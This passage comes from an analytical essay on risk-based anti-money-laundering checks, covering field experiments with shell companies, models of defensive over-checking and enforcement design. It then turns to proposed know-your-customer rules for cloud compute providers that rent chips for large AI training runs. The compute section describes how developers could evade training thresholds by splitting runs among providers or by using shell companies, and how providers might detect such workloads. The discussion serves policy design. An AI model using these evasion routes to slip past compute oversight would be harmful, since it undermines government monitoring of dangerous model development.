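The Pakistani connection and the demand for secrecy each led to more refusals and fewer offers of both kinds. The corruption-risk companies got fewer replies than the Australian and New Zealand ones, but so did the American companies. Banks that did reply treated the corruption-risk companies much like any others. Findley and colleagues conclude that risk affected whether banks would deal with a customer, but not how closely they checked the customers they were willing to take. About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not say that these had to be the owner's, so an employee's passport might have been enough.

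In a survey before the results were known, 116 scholars of international political economy predicted much larger effects. The 2021 draft describes banks as "remarkably insensitive to risk", but the published version is milder. The abstract of *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, calls banks "moderately responsive to risk" and reports small effects and no response to the size of the business.

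That last result is hard to reconcile with the view that banks knowingly accept dirty money for the fees, since such a bank should have preferred the $30 million customer. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) suggest that staff may be following a routine, applying a standard procedure to every inquiry, but the experiment did not observe what happened inside any bank.

The effects may also look smaller than they are. About three quarters of the banks had ignored a harmless test email before the experiment began. If only a quarter of banks ever answer such emails, a profile that raises refusals by 12 percentage points among those banks will raise them by only 3 points across all emails.

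The Pakistan result has a flaw of its own. One of the two entities was a trust, and the other was a company that, as the emails disclosed, Pakistan had not finished registering after two years. A bank could reasonably refuse the company because it did not yet exist, regardless of any concern about terrorism.

### From a reply to an opened account

A firm that gives a friendly first reply may still change its terms before finishing the deal. However, Allred and colleagues report that in an earlier study of company agents, Sharman followed 45 providers to the last step and bought three companies, and none of the providers changed its demands along the way.

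A bank has more steps between an inquiry and an open account. The employee who answers a general inbox may send everyone the same list of documents and leave a colleague to assess risk when reading the application. The bank would ask about the source of funds or seek a senior manager's approval at that later stage, which an email experiment cannot observe. Findley, Nielson and Sharman knew this, and in *A Field Experiment on Regulatory Compliance in the Finance Industry* (2020) they planned to test the later checks much better by opening accounts at some of the banks, transferring money between them, and sending someone to make inquiries in person in seven financial centers.

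A failure to reply is also hard to interpret. The researchers sent a harmless follow-up to company agents that had never answered, and more than 90 percent ignored that too. They also telephoned 95 banks that had not replied, and more than three quarters were unreachable. Most failures to reply are therefore probably due to neglect or a lack of interest in foreign customers. Neglect should affect all the profiles equally, so it should not explain why risky profiles received fewer replies. That difference may reflect fear of a scam as much as fear of laundering. One agent replied to an apparently Danish consultant that the email was surely fraudulent.

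The results for agents do not apply to banks, which have compliance departments and face inspections and large fines. When the researchers asked about 7,000 intermediaries to arrange bank accounts, the intermediaries were even less sensitive to risk than the banks.

### Bad design or poor enforcement?

Both experiments mainly measured whether a firm asks who the owner is, which FATF's standard requires whatever the customer's risk. If every firm complied, the rate would be 100 percent for every customer profile, so a rate that does not vary with risk does not by itself count against the risk-based approach. The real failure is the low level of compliance with a requirement that left firms little discretion. In the first experiment, 22 percent of all replies offered a company with no identification.

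This points to weak enforcement, or to countries that had never imposed the duty on company agents. The havens worked under the same international standard as the rich countries and did far better. One of the randomized prompts also suggests that enforcement matters. When the email to American providers mentioned that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, enforced disclosure, offers without identification fell from 11.1 to 7.6 percent of emails. Elsewhere, mentioning FATF and legal penalties had no significant effect on such offers. American providers had good reason to fear the IRS, whereas FATF cannot fine anyone. The IRS warning mostly led providers to stop replying, and hardly any more of them asked for documents.

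The evidence on refusals and silence is more troubling for the risk-based approach itself, which is meant to make firms examine risky customers more closely. In both experiments, firms that reacted to risk mostly avoided the customer. The tile importer, with suppliers in Morocco and a shareholder in Cyprus, might never hear back from several banks, and an inspector would find no file explaining why.

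Neither experiment shows whether fixed rules would do better, because neither compared firms under fixed rules with firms under a risk-based regime. Researchers could test this by sending the same inquiries to banks in the EU before and after its new Regulation starts to apply on July 10, 2027, and to British banks as a control group. They would have to continue the inquiries long enough to see whether banks ask riskier customers about the source of their money, since a request for a passport reveals little about how a bank uses its judgment.

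## Why firms with discretion may still check everyone

A bank that asks for as many documents from a florist as from a scrap-gold dealer may be following a routine, as Findley, Nielson and Sharman suspected. It may also be saving money. If missing a single criminal would cost the bank enough, checking every customer is its cheapest policy, even when it can tell risky customers from safe ones fairly well.

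### What a missed criminal costs the bank

Let p be the chance that a customer is a criminal, L the bank's loss if it misses one, and c the cost of a full check. A bank that considers only its own costs makes the check when

p × L > c.

A hypothetical bank has 10,000 customers, of whom 10 are criminals. Its risk score flags 9 of the criminals and 5 percent of the honest customers, about 509 people, so 1.8 percent of flagged customers are criminals. The other 9,491 customers include one criminal. A full check costs €500 and, for simplicity, exposes any criminal who is checked.

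If missing a criminal costs the bank €1 million, the expected loss from not checking a flagged customer is about €17,700, far more than the price of the check. For an unflagged customer the expected loss is about €105, so the bank does not check them. The table shows the cost of the checks plus the loss from the criminals the bank misses.

| Loss per missed criminal | Check nobody | Check flagged customers | Check everyone |
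|---|---|---|---|
| €20,000 | €0.20 million | €0.27 million | €5 million |
| €1 million | €10 million | €1.25 million | €5 million |
| €5 million | €50 million | €5.25 million | €5 million |

If each missed criminal costs the bank less than about €28,000, the bank does best to check nobody. If each costs more than about €4.7 million, it checks everyone, and its risk tiers no longer affect what it does. The risk-based approach works as intended only between those two amounts.

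Checking everyone is sometimes justified. Extending the checks from flagged customers to all customers costs the bank another €4.7 million and catches one more criminal. If that criminal would have done €5 million of damage, the extra checks are worth the money. If the damage would have been €1 million but the bank fears a €5 million loss, they are defensive over-compliance. The bank's calculation also leaves out the time that nearly 9,500 honest customers spend answering questions.

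The upper limit is sensitive to the number of criminals and the cost of a check. The bank in the example knows how many of its customers are criminals, which no real bank does. If it thinks it may have 50 instead of 10, and its score is just as accurate, checking everyone becomes worthwhile at about €950,000. If software cuts the cost of a check to €50, the limit is about €475,000 even with 10 criminals.

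### Blame, uncertainty and hindsight

The loss L depends on how likely the miss is to come to light, how likely the supervisor is to blame the bank for it, and how much that blame costs. Suppose one miss in ten comes to light, and blame costs the bank €50 million in fines, remediation and lost business. If the supervisor accepts four out of five of these misses as the result of reasonable decisions, L is €1 million and the bank keeps its tiers. If the supervisor never accepts them, L is €5 million and the bank checks everyone, even though the law and the fine are the same.

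Hindsight makes the supervisor less forgiving. Suppose the criminal the score missed is a florist whose cash takings rose by a fifth. An inspector who knows she was laundering money will see the increase as a warning. Hundreds of honest shopkeepers may have had the same increase, but the inspector has no reason to read their files.

A bank can also incur costs over a customer who has done nothing wrong. Suppose an inspector samples one file in 100 and faults half of the sampled files that had only light checks, and each fault costs the bank €100,000 to correct. That adds €500 to the expected cost of leaving any customer unchecked. With L at only €1 million, the total for an unflagged customer rises to €605, so the bank checks her too. Vague supervisory expectations can therefore eliminate the tiers even without a large fine for a missed criminal.

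Power (2004), in *The Risk Management of Everything*, a lecture to accountants, describes the same behavior well beyond banking. He distinguishes the primary risk that a professional is supposed to handle, such as false company accounts, from the secondary risk of losing money or reputation over it. He argues that organizations put more and more effort into managing secondary risk. This is rational for each organization, because a judgment that was reasonable at the time can look wrong later. He mentions new British money laundering rules, which the press expected to produce a wave of defensive reports from accountants and lawyers. He also says that university references had become so defensive and bland that employers hired consultants to investigate applicants.

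Power's examples illustrate the argument but do not test it, and he calls his own survey of old accountancy magazines impressionistic. The calculation above omits his point that organizations can exaggerate imagined legal risks through their own procedures. A bank may therefore act as if L were €5 million when it is much lower. Regulators have reputations to protect too. They may announce in advance that some failures are inevitable, but that is unlikely to satisfy people who lose their savings. A supervisor who fears blame for the next scandal has a reason to demand more checks, because banks and their customers pay for them.

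### Takáts's model of excessive reporting

The economist Előd Takáts worked out a similar problem formally for reports of suspicious transactions. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, borrows the fable of the boy who raised so many false alarms that nobody listened when the wolf came. His model has one bank, one government and one transaction, and makes these assumptions:

- The bank can pay to examine the transaction, and then gets an imperfect signal of whether it is laundering.
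- It can file a report or stay silent, but it cannot convey how suspicious it is.
- The government decides how hard to investigate based on whether it received a report.
- It fines the bank only for laundering that it successfully prosecutes and the bank did not report. A false alarm costs the bank nothing except the effort of filing.
- Both sides are risk neutral, so a 1 percent chance of losing €100 million counts the same as a certain loss of €1 million.

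If fines are too low, the bank does not examine the transaction. If they are in a middle range, the bank examines it and reports only when the signal is bad. If they are too high, the bank reports whatever the signal. The government then learns nothing from a report and prosecutes no more laundering than if the bank had never looked. Society is worse off than with no fines, because it has also paid for the useless work. Takáts calls the rise and fall of prosecutions as fines increase an "Information Laffer curve", after the idea that very high tax rates bring in less revenue.

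The upper limit follows the same rule as the customer checks. The bank reports a transaction that looks lawful when the remaining chance of laundering, times the chance that the government would discover it, times the fine, exceeds the cost of filing. Takáts concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate serious laundering more thoroughly and the bank is therefore already more likely to be caught. If the chance of discovery doubles, halving the fine keeps the bank's incentive the same.

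His argument about incentives also applies to customer checks, but unnecessary checks do different damage from unnecessary reports. An investigator cannot tell useful reports from useless ones, so each extra report makes the others less informative. A bank that checks everyone still knows what each check found. The extra checks waste money and customers' time, but they make criminals harder to spot only if overstretched staff begin to rush.

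Takáts finds American data consistent with his model, though he calls the evidence scattered. Banks' suspicious activity reports grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. Total fines rose sixfold from 1996 to 2001. But prosecutions may have declined for other reasons, such as investigators shifting their attention to terrorism after September 2001. National totals also cannot show whether the banks that feared fines most filed the weakest reports.

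### When weak penalties produce neglect

Dalla Pellegrina and Masciandaro (2008), in *The Risk Based Approach in the New European Anti-Money Laundering Legislation*, worry about the opposite mistake. They model a lawmaker, a supervisor and a financial firm, all risk neutral. The lawmaker wants as many useful reports as possible, and their number is

X = e + T,

where e is the firm's effort and T is higher when launderers use crude methods that are easy to spot. The lawmaker sees only X. A lazy bank dealing with crude launderers may file as many useful reports as a diligent bank dealing with sophisticated ones. The lazy bank can therefore save money and claim that its launderers are too clever.

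Dalla Pellegrina and Masciandaro say that firms have more room to do this under a risk-based approach than under fixed rules. They assert this without deriving it, but it is plausible because an inspector can count the items on a fixed list, while a bank that designed its own checks can always give reasons for having done less.

They also blame the rules-based approach for large numbers of useless reports. Takáts argues more convincingly that the excess comes from reports that depend on a bank's suspicion. He points out that banks can prove whether they obeyed a fixed rule, such as reporting cash transactions above $10,000, so fear of fines does not make them report more than the rule requires.

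The two models reach opposite results partly because each leaves something out. In Dalla Pellegrina and Masciandaro's model, useless reports do no direct harm, and in Takáts's, a bank either examines a transaction properly or not at all. A real bank can do many checks badly. Inspectors can easily see how many documents it has collected but not how carefully it reviewed them, so it may collect documents from everyone and review them with little thought. Tick-box compliance and defensive over-compliance would then occur together.

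A firm can also turn the customer away. Dalla Pellegrina and Masciandaro mention that a firm may close a service if monitoring it costs too much. Suppose each flagged customer's account in the invented example would earn the bank €300 over its lifetime. The €500 check costs more than that, so the bank refuses all 509 flagged customers, about 500 of whom are honest. The bank would still refuse them if penalties were harsher, but it might accept them if the check cost less.

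A government can avoid both neglect and excess more easily when the risk score is accurate. With the score above, the bank will use tiers if its expected loss from missing a criminal is anywhere between €28,000 and €4.7 million, so a regulator can misjudge the penalty badly and still do no harm. Suppose instead that the score catches only 6 of the 10 criminals and flags 40 percent of honest customers. The bank will then use tiers only if the expected loss is between about €334,000 and €750,000. A regulator who does not know how likely a missed criminal is to be discovered could easily set a penalty that puts the loss outside that range. If supervisors discover one missed criminal in 100, for example, even a €30 million penalty creates an expected loss of only €300,000, and the bank would check nobody.

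Evidence from Italy suggests that supervisory pressure can improve banks' reporting of suspicious transactions. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compares changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks over the same period. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially when the authorities followed it with some kind of intervention. The published version, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions* (2024), finds that the increase included reports that mattered financially and to investigators. It also offers suggestive evidence that banks tried harder and became better at screening.

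If fear of blame had only produced more false alarms, most of the additional reports should have been poor. The result is consistent with Takáts's model, which also predicts better information as pressure rises from a low level. It suggests that Italian banks had not reached the point where more pressure does harm. Banks may also learn something from an inspection that they would not learn from a fine alone.

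Some firms seem to need more than a modest penalty. UBS Financial Services had paid $14.5 million in an earlier case before its record fine in 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The first penalty evidently did not prevent the second case, though it is impossible to tell from one repeat offender what size of penalty would have worked.

### Changing the calculation

Suppose the invented bank expects to lose €5 million for each criminal it misses. The expected loss from not checking an unflagged customer is then €527, slightly more than the €500 a check costs, so the bank checks everyone. If the fine were a tenth lower, the bank would check only flagged customers. But a government seldom knows how close a bank is to either limit, and the limits vary with a bank's customers and scores.

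A safe harbor is a promise not to penalize a firm that meets stated conditions. If it covers a bank's decision not to check unflagged customers, its expected loss from that decision falls to zero and the bank stops checking them. Takáts suggests a period without fines for banks that report well. The promise must bind everyone who can punish the bank. According to Takáts, the prosecution of AmSouth, an American bank, alarmed other banks, which felt exposed to several regulators and local prosecutors. The Justice Department then centralized decisions about such cases.

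A safe harbor can also encourage neglect, since a bank could save money by adjusting its score to flag fewer people. The supervisor would need to test the score before granting protection and keep testing it afterwards. As with capped accounts, the protection need not cover a bank that ignores warning signs.

Penalties for over-checking make unnecessary checks more expensive. In this example a fee of €30 per full check is enough, because it raises the cost of a check to €530, above the expected loss of €527 from not checking. The supervisor can charge the fee on every full check without deciding which were unnecessary, because a flagged customer represents an expected loss of more than €88,000 and the bank will check her anyway. Takáts proposes a similar fee for reports and shows that, in his model, it can always produce the best result. The government could return the money to the industry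 as a whole, so that banks pay for excessive reporting without losing money overall.

The fee would be difficult to apply to customer checks. A bank could rename its full check, or split it into several requests that each escape the charge. The right fee also depends on how much the bank expects to lose per miss. If that is €10 million, the fee would have to exceed €550, which might lead the bank to refuse more of the flagged customers. Few politicians would want to defend charging banks for full checks after a terrorist attack.

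Supervisors can reduce uncertainty about inspections by publishing examples. In the earlier case, an inspector faulted half of the sampled files with light checks, which added €500 to the expected cost of leaving a customer alone. If clear examples reduce the share faulted to one in ten, the added cost falls to €100, and a bank with L at €1 million goes back to tiered checks. The examples must include light checks that the supervisor accepted, because examples of other banks' failures alone would make everyone more cautious. Launderers can also read the examples, and Takáts says the American authorities deliberately left "suspicious" vague, partly so that criminals could not rely on simple rules to avoid a report. Banks may also treat the examples as obligations, as the Dutch auditors warned.

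Graded sanctions reserve the largest penalties for the worst failures. FinCEN proposed this approach for banks in April 2026, and accepts that no institution can detect every illicit transaction. The proposal would reassure a bank that accidentally skipped one of its own checks, but it would be less reassuring to a bank that missed a criminal because its policy was not to check unflagged customers. That policy applied to about 9,500 people, so the decision was systemic even if only one criminal benefited. Examiners would judge the policy's design knowing that it had failed, and if they concluded that the design was bad, the proposal's higher threshold for penalties would not protect the bank.

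Better supervision can reduce neglect without larger fines. In Dalla Pellegrina and Masciandaro's model, appointing a supervisor is worthwhile only if the maximum fine exceeds

z × q / ((1 − q) × (2r − 1)),

where z is the cost of the supervisor, q the chance that launderers are sophisticated, and r the chance that the supervisor correctly judges whether they are. Suppose z is €100,000 and q is one half. If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the maximum fine must exceed €500,000. At 90 percent, €125,000 is enough. A supervisor who judges well should also blame fewer banks for reasonable decisions, which reduces over-checking. Good supervisors cost more, however.

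Dalla Pellegrina and Masciandaro also want to reward firms that produce useful reports, perhaps through a rating that counts in banking supervision or reduces their taxes. This would encourage a lazy bank to work harder, but it would not reduce over-checking. A reward for each criminal caught affects the bank's calculation in the same way as a larger fine for each one missed. If the reward and the fine together came to more than €4.7 million, the bank would still check everyone.

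Power doubts that changing liability law would achieve much by itself, because defensive habits have become part of how organizations work. He calls for "safe havens for judgement", where the public accepts that a reasonable decision can turn out badly but real wrongdoers are still punished. A bank that relaxed its checks alone would stand out at the next inspection, so a supervisor who wants lighter checks on low-risk customers would have to ask all banks for them at the same time.

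## Proposals to check compute customers by the scale of training

Companies that train large AI models often rent chips from a compute provider, such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure. In 2023 American providers had no duty to verify who these customers were. A firm tied to the Chinese military could not legally buy the most advanced American chips, but it could rent time on them over the internet. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed closing this gap with customer checks modeled on those of banks.

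The checks target customers whom the government wants to keep away from powerful chips, such as companies on its list of restricted foreign buyers, and training runs that the government wants to know about, even if a respectable company is behind them. Egan and Heim worry that future general-purpose models could help an amateur design a biological weapon or could automate attacks on computer systems. A bank looks for the proceeds of past crimes, but a compute provider would be checking a customer before the model exists. The provider would have few past offenders to learn from when judging which customers are dangerous.

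### Two research proposals

Egan and Heim proposed applying full checks only to customers whose total compute use passes a set number of operations. They suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4, an OpenAI model whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models were that large in 2023, so the work would have fallen on a few big providers and their biggest customers.

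For a customer above the threshold, the provider would:

- obtain the company's name, proof of incorporation and registered address, and the names of its directors and senior managers;
- identify everyone who owns at least 25 percent or exercises substantial control, and verify the details against official registers;
- ask in general terms what the computing power is for, and watch for use that does not fit the answer;
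- report any customer that matches a "high-risk" profile set by the government.

The profile might include a place on a sanctions list, an unclear source of funding, "strong links" to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing power than the most advanced models normally need. An employee can check the sanctions list but has to judge whether a link is strong.

Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate a customer's total operations without seeing its code or data. Egan and Heim propose warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and want the provider to cut off a customer that reaches the threshold without passing the checks. They also suggest combining their scheme with light identity checks on all cloud customers.

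*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a larger role for compute providers. Besides identifying customers, providers would protect models from theft, record how much computing power each customer uses, verify customers' claims about their work, and withhold chips from those who break the rules. For example, a provider might refuse to start a very large training run until the developer proved that it had notified the government. The proposal covers domestic customers too, since a dangerous model could come from an American company as easily as from a foreign one. The paper presents this as a concept for debate and leaves much of the legal design open.

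### The Commerce Department's two sets of checks

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, published a proposed rule in January 2024. The rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, combined two schemes with different origins.

The identity checks came from Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021. The order targeted foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them, and move to new ones before investigators can catch up. The checks had no compute threshold and covered even free trials. Providers would collect every customer's name, address, payment source, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, but would have to verify only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. Each provider would design "risk-based" procedures that gave it a reasonable belief about who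 the customer was, much as American banks have done since 2003. It would keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used, and certify its program to the department every year.

The requirement to report training runs came from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. A provider would have to report a foreign customer that trained a large model capable of aiding cyberattacks. The report would include the customer's identity and contact details and the existence of the training run. The department would publish the technical conditions that made a model reportable and update them as technology changed. Heim and colleagues give the order's threshold as 10^26 operations.

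A published threshold is a rule in Kaplow's sense, but the duty to report was less definite. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, it covered any transaction that the provider knew "results or could result" in such training, and knowledge included awareness of a high probability. Almost any rental of a big enough cluster could result in a large model, so a provider that feared penalties would probably have reported every such rental.

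President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025. This removed the legal basis for the training reports and for the requirement that foreign resellers of American cloud services verify their own customers. The identity checks kept their legal basis because they rest on the separate 2021 order. But the 2024 proposal binds nobody until the department issues a final rule.

### The rule of November 2026

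The next federal measure was an export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, took effect on November 19, 2026, while the department was still inviting comments. Suppliers need a license to provide advanced chips to a data center if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media.

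Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. Export rules calculate a chip's score by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. A hypothetical chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 16,000, so 750 of them reach the threshold.

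| | Who is checked | Threshold | What the government receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim, 2023 | All very large customers | Total operations, at first about GPT-4's | Reports on high-risk customers |
| Commerce identity checks, proposed 2024 | Foreign customers and owners | None | Yearly certification of the provider's program |
| Commerce training reports, proposed 2024 | Foreign customers training large models | 10^26 operations | The customer's identity and the existence of the run |
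| Export rule, 2026 | Customers with Chinese or certain other parents | 12 million units of capacity | License applications |

The 2026 rule limits capacity, meaning how fast a customer could compute, whereas the earlier schemes counted operations over time. A provider can therefore tell from the contract whether a customer is over the limit. But the rule depends on the customer's nationality, so an Indian or American company could rent 50,000 chips without being covered.

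The rule leaves its standard of care open. Data centers must perform "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership, and a license depends on what the exporter or operator knew. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press statement *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Providers must therefore guess how the bureau will interpret a standard that others drafted.

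### A run of 10^26 operations from the provider's side

The operations in a training run equal

n × u × t,

where n is the number of chips, u the useful operations each performs per second, and t the time in seconds. Suppose u is 4 × 10^14. A run of 10^26 operations then takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. With 50,000 chips, that is 58 days. At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour, the customer would pay about $139 million.

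Egan and Heim point out that customers negotiate contracts of this size with a sales team and must ask in advance because chips are scarce. The provider would know weeks ahead that a customer wanted 50,000 chips with fast connections between them for two months. It could finish its checks before delivery, so the warnings at 50 and 80 percent would matter mainly for customers whose use grew unexpectedly.

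Once the run starts, the provider can see a good deal more. Heim and colleagues sort the information by how easily a customer could falsify it:

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, internet address | Yes | Often |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, but the run becomes less efficient |
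| How busy each chip is | At some providers | Yes, but the run becomes less efficient |
| Code and training data | No | The provider does not look |

In a typical large training run, the chips stay busy at a steady rate, exchange data in regular patterns, and send little to the outside world. A service that answers users' questions has different traffic. Heim and colleagues cite software that told AI workloads apart with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. They warn that researchers mostly ran the test workloads themselves on a few hardware setups, so real workloads would vary more, and that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high. If a provider hosted 1,000 large workloads a year and 10 were reportable, software that was wrong 5 percent of the time in both directions would wrongly flag about 50 workloads and correctly flag 9 or 10, so someone would have to ask the customer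 before reporting.

A provider knows exactly how many chip-hours a customer has used but has to estimate the number of operations from them. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 days, or 130 million chip-hours. That implies each chip does useful work at about half the speed assumed above. Two providers could host identical runs and disagree about whether the runs had crossed the threshold, unless the government published a single rate for converting chip-hours to operations for each type of chip.

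Providers would also need to know which computation to count. A customer might spend half of the 58 days on experiments and half on the final model, which would then take only 5 × 10^25 operations. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer's total use may be two to four times the amount used in the final training run. A threshold on the customer's total is easy to apply, but it also catches models whose final training run is below the threshold. A threshold on a single run is closer to what the government wants to know, but the provider must rely on the customer's description or on software that sometimes makes mistakes.

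### Splitting the run among five providers

Egan and Heim expect some customers to split training runs among providers, as bank depositors split cash payments to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. If a developer divides a run of 10^26 operations equally among five providers, each handles 2 × 10^25 operations, or about 14 million chip-hours. That is 20 percent of the threshold, too little to trigger even the first warning. Splitting the run among three providers would be enough to avoid the warning at 50 percent.

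The split works less well if the developer rents 10,000 chips from each provider at the same time and trains one model across all of them. The five sites would have to exchange large amounts of data, which is slow, and each provider would notice unusual traffic leaving its building. The developer could instead rent 50,000 chips from one provider for 12 days, save the unfinished model, and move on to the next provider. The traffic inside each data center would look normal, and each provider would see only a short contract. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of use as well as the total, because a customer using 50,000 chips is working fast enough to reach 10^26 operations in two months, even if it leaves after 12 days.

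To keep every share below a threshold T, a developer needs more than

C / T

providers, where C is the size of the whole run. Heim and colleagues argue that splitting would be difficult in practice because each new generation of models needs about ten times as much compute as the last. With a threshold just above the current generation, a developer of the next would need more than ten providers, and few companies can supply clusters that large. This is persuasive for a run of 10^27 operations and a threshold of 10^26. It offers no protection against a run only slightly over the line, for which two providers are enough.

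Providers could catch both kinds of splitting by comparing their customers, though American competition law may restrict what rivals can share. Egan and Heim mention a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. It works only if both know the customer by the same name. A developer could evade it by setting up five companies, each with a different owner on paper, and the shell-company experiments give little reason to think this would be hard. The 2026 export rule counts data centers together only if they share work and copy data as a unified whole, so it would probably not combine those of five competing providers that had rented to the same customer.

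### Does training compute measure risk?

Egan and Heim acknowledge that some smaller, specialized models already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons in 2023. A threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers will miss these models. Egan and Heim reply that no single scheme can cover everything, and that a threshold low enough to catch them would produce more reports than the government could handle. Order 14110 tried to address this by separately covering models trained mainly on biological sequence data. But a provider cannot see what data a customer uses, so this criterion depends on the customer's honesty.

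Better methods also let developers achieve the same results with less compute. If the amount needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that once took 10^26 operations to train would take 1.25 × 10^25 after three years, which 50,000 chips can perform in about a week. Both papers recommend that the government review the threshold regularly and lower it if necessary. Each reduction would bring in more customers, as would the growth of training runs, which Egan and Heim said were doubling in size every 6 to 12 months. The scheme may therefore become more expensive, since its low cost depends on covering few customers.

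A better answer, from Heim and colleagues, is that new abilities tend to appear first in the models that use the most compute, so a threshold near the top can give the government early warning of what others will soon be able to do more cheaply. This is a good argument for reports about training runs but a weaker one for looking for malicious customers above that threshold, because a criminal group is more likely to arrive later, with a smaller order and a method that somebody else has published.

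Much of the possible harm also comes after training. A thief who copies a finished model needs no large training run, and a developer can add abilities to an existing model with comparatively little compute. Egan and Heim deliberately left the use of finished models out of their proposal. Heim and colleagues would monitor it too, arguing that the compute used to run a model indicates how many copies are running and how fast. A provider could see that a customer was running a model on a large scale, but not whether the model was answering homework questions or writing malicious software.

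De Koker's objection to judging bank accounts by value alone also applies to compute thresholds. An amount limits how much harm is possible but is little evidence of whether harm will occur. A customer who rents 50,000 chips is most likely a well-known company, just as the holder of a large bank account is most likely honest. Heim and colleagues accept that the threshold is blunt and suggest adding other signs, such as the type of data, the design of the model and its ability to act without supervision, though providers can measure few of these today.

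The case for using training compute is mostly practical. A provider can calculate it before the run, from figures that the customer can hardly falsify and without reading anything confidential. This makes it a good way to decide which customers to question, though neither paper tests how well it predicts which models turn out to be dangerous. Banks have no comparable measure. Training compute would become much less useful if developers no longer needed large clusters, a possibility that Heim and colleagues take seriously.

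### A scheme in three tiers

A government could combine these proposals by sorting customers according to the total computing operations their contracts allow in a year, counting related companies together.

| Tier | Contracted operations | Fixed duties | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10^25 | Record name, contact details and payment source; search the restricted lists | How the provider verifies a name |
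| 2 | 10^25 to 10^26 | Identify owners of 25 percent or more and the ultimate parent; obtain a statement of purpose; notify a central register | Whether the provider finds the statement believable |
| 3 | 10^26 or more | All of the above; report to the government before the run starts | Whether the government asks for more, sets conditions or objects |

At the speed assumed earlier, tier 2 starts at 6.9 million chip-hours, or 5,000 chips for 58 days. Each share of the run split among five providers would fall into tier 2, and the register would add up the shares. Providers would report only to the government, so they would not learn about their rivals' customers. A developer would need more than ten providers to keep a run of 10^26 operations out of tier 2. The developer could still defeat the register by using unrelated shell companies, so ownership checks matter most in tier 2.

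Kaplow's cost comparison supports this division. Tier 1 contains nearly all accounts, and they are similar, so a short list saves money on each. Tier 3 might contain a few dozen contracts a year, few enough for an official to consider each one. The government would also make the hardest decision itself, since a cloud company has no special skill in judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Heim and colleagues note that the 2023 order gave nobody explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer's run.

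Tick-box compliance would be most likely in tier 1, because customers can invent most of what they enter in a form. Several people who commented on the Commerce Department's early plans expected skilled hackers to get past any identity check. The list would still give investigators somewhere to start, but the government should not expect more from it. In the upper tiers, an inspector could compare the paperwork with physical evidence, which bank inspectors lack when they check what an account is for. For example, if a customer says it is running a chatbot, but its chips have been working at a constant rate for six weeks with hardly any outside traffic, the stated purpose is probably false.

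Expectations would be inconsistent wherever providers had to interpret phrases such as "strong links" to a country or "robust" diligence. One provider might count a director's former post at a Chinese university as a strong link, and another might not. A single authority could reduce this inconsistency by publishing the conversion rates for chips and anonymized examples of statements it had accepted and rejected, and by answering questions in writing before a contract begins. It could also test for consistency by giving the same customer file to several inspectors, which banking supervisors seem never to have tried. The Commerce Department's lower estimate was that its 2024 proposal would affect about 25 providers, few enough to compare directly. Its upper estimate was 1,837, which counted every company that might resell cloud services.

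Excessive caution is a greater danger in tier 1 than in tier 3. A provider would not lightly refuse a customer who offered $139 million, and a check costing $50,000 would be less than 0.04 percent of that price. In tier 3, a provider is more likely to repeat the fault the FSA found among British relationship managers, who were too close to profitable customers to question them. But a foreign graduate student who rents eight chips brings in almost nothing, and the provider may prefer to turn the student away if a mistake can lead to criminal penalties, as knowing violations could under the 2024 proposal. The law could therefore state that a provider has met its duty to check a customer once it completes the tier 1 list, unless it ignores an obvious warning. The 2024 proposal also included a useful requirement that every provider have a way to help legitimate customers who failed verification.

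Customer tiers do not cover developers that own their chips. Google, for example, trains models in its own data centers, and a company can hardly be trusted to report itself as a suspicious customer. Order 14110 required owners to report their clusters, but only those capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of 50,000 chips would have been exempt unless each chip could perform more than 2 × 10^15 operations per second, although half that speed would be ample for the 58-day run. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers in such cases. The government would then supervise the developer directly, and would need inspectors who could read the cluster's records without a provider's help.

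Customers could also avoid the checks by renting compute abroad. Both papers propose an international body like FATF to align national rules, and Heim and colleagues would make access to advanced chips conditional on joining. This condition could work while the United States and its allies control the supply of those chips. A country that wanted to attract data centers might still adopt the required law and enforce it lightly, as many FATF members have done with their rules on customer checks.
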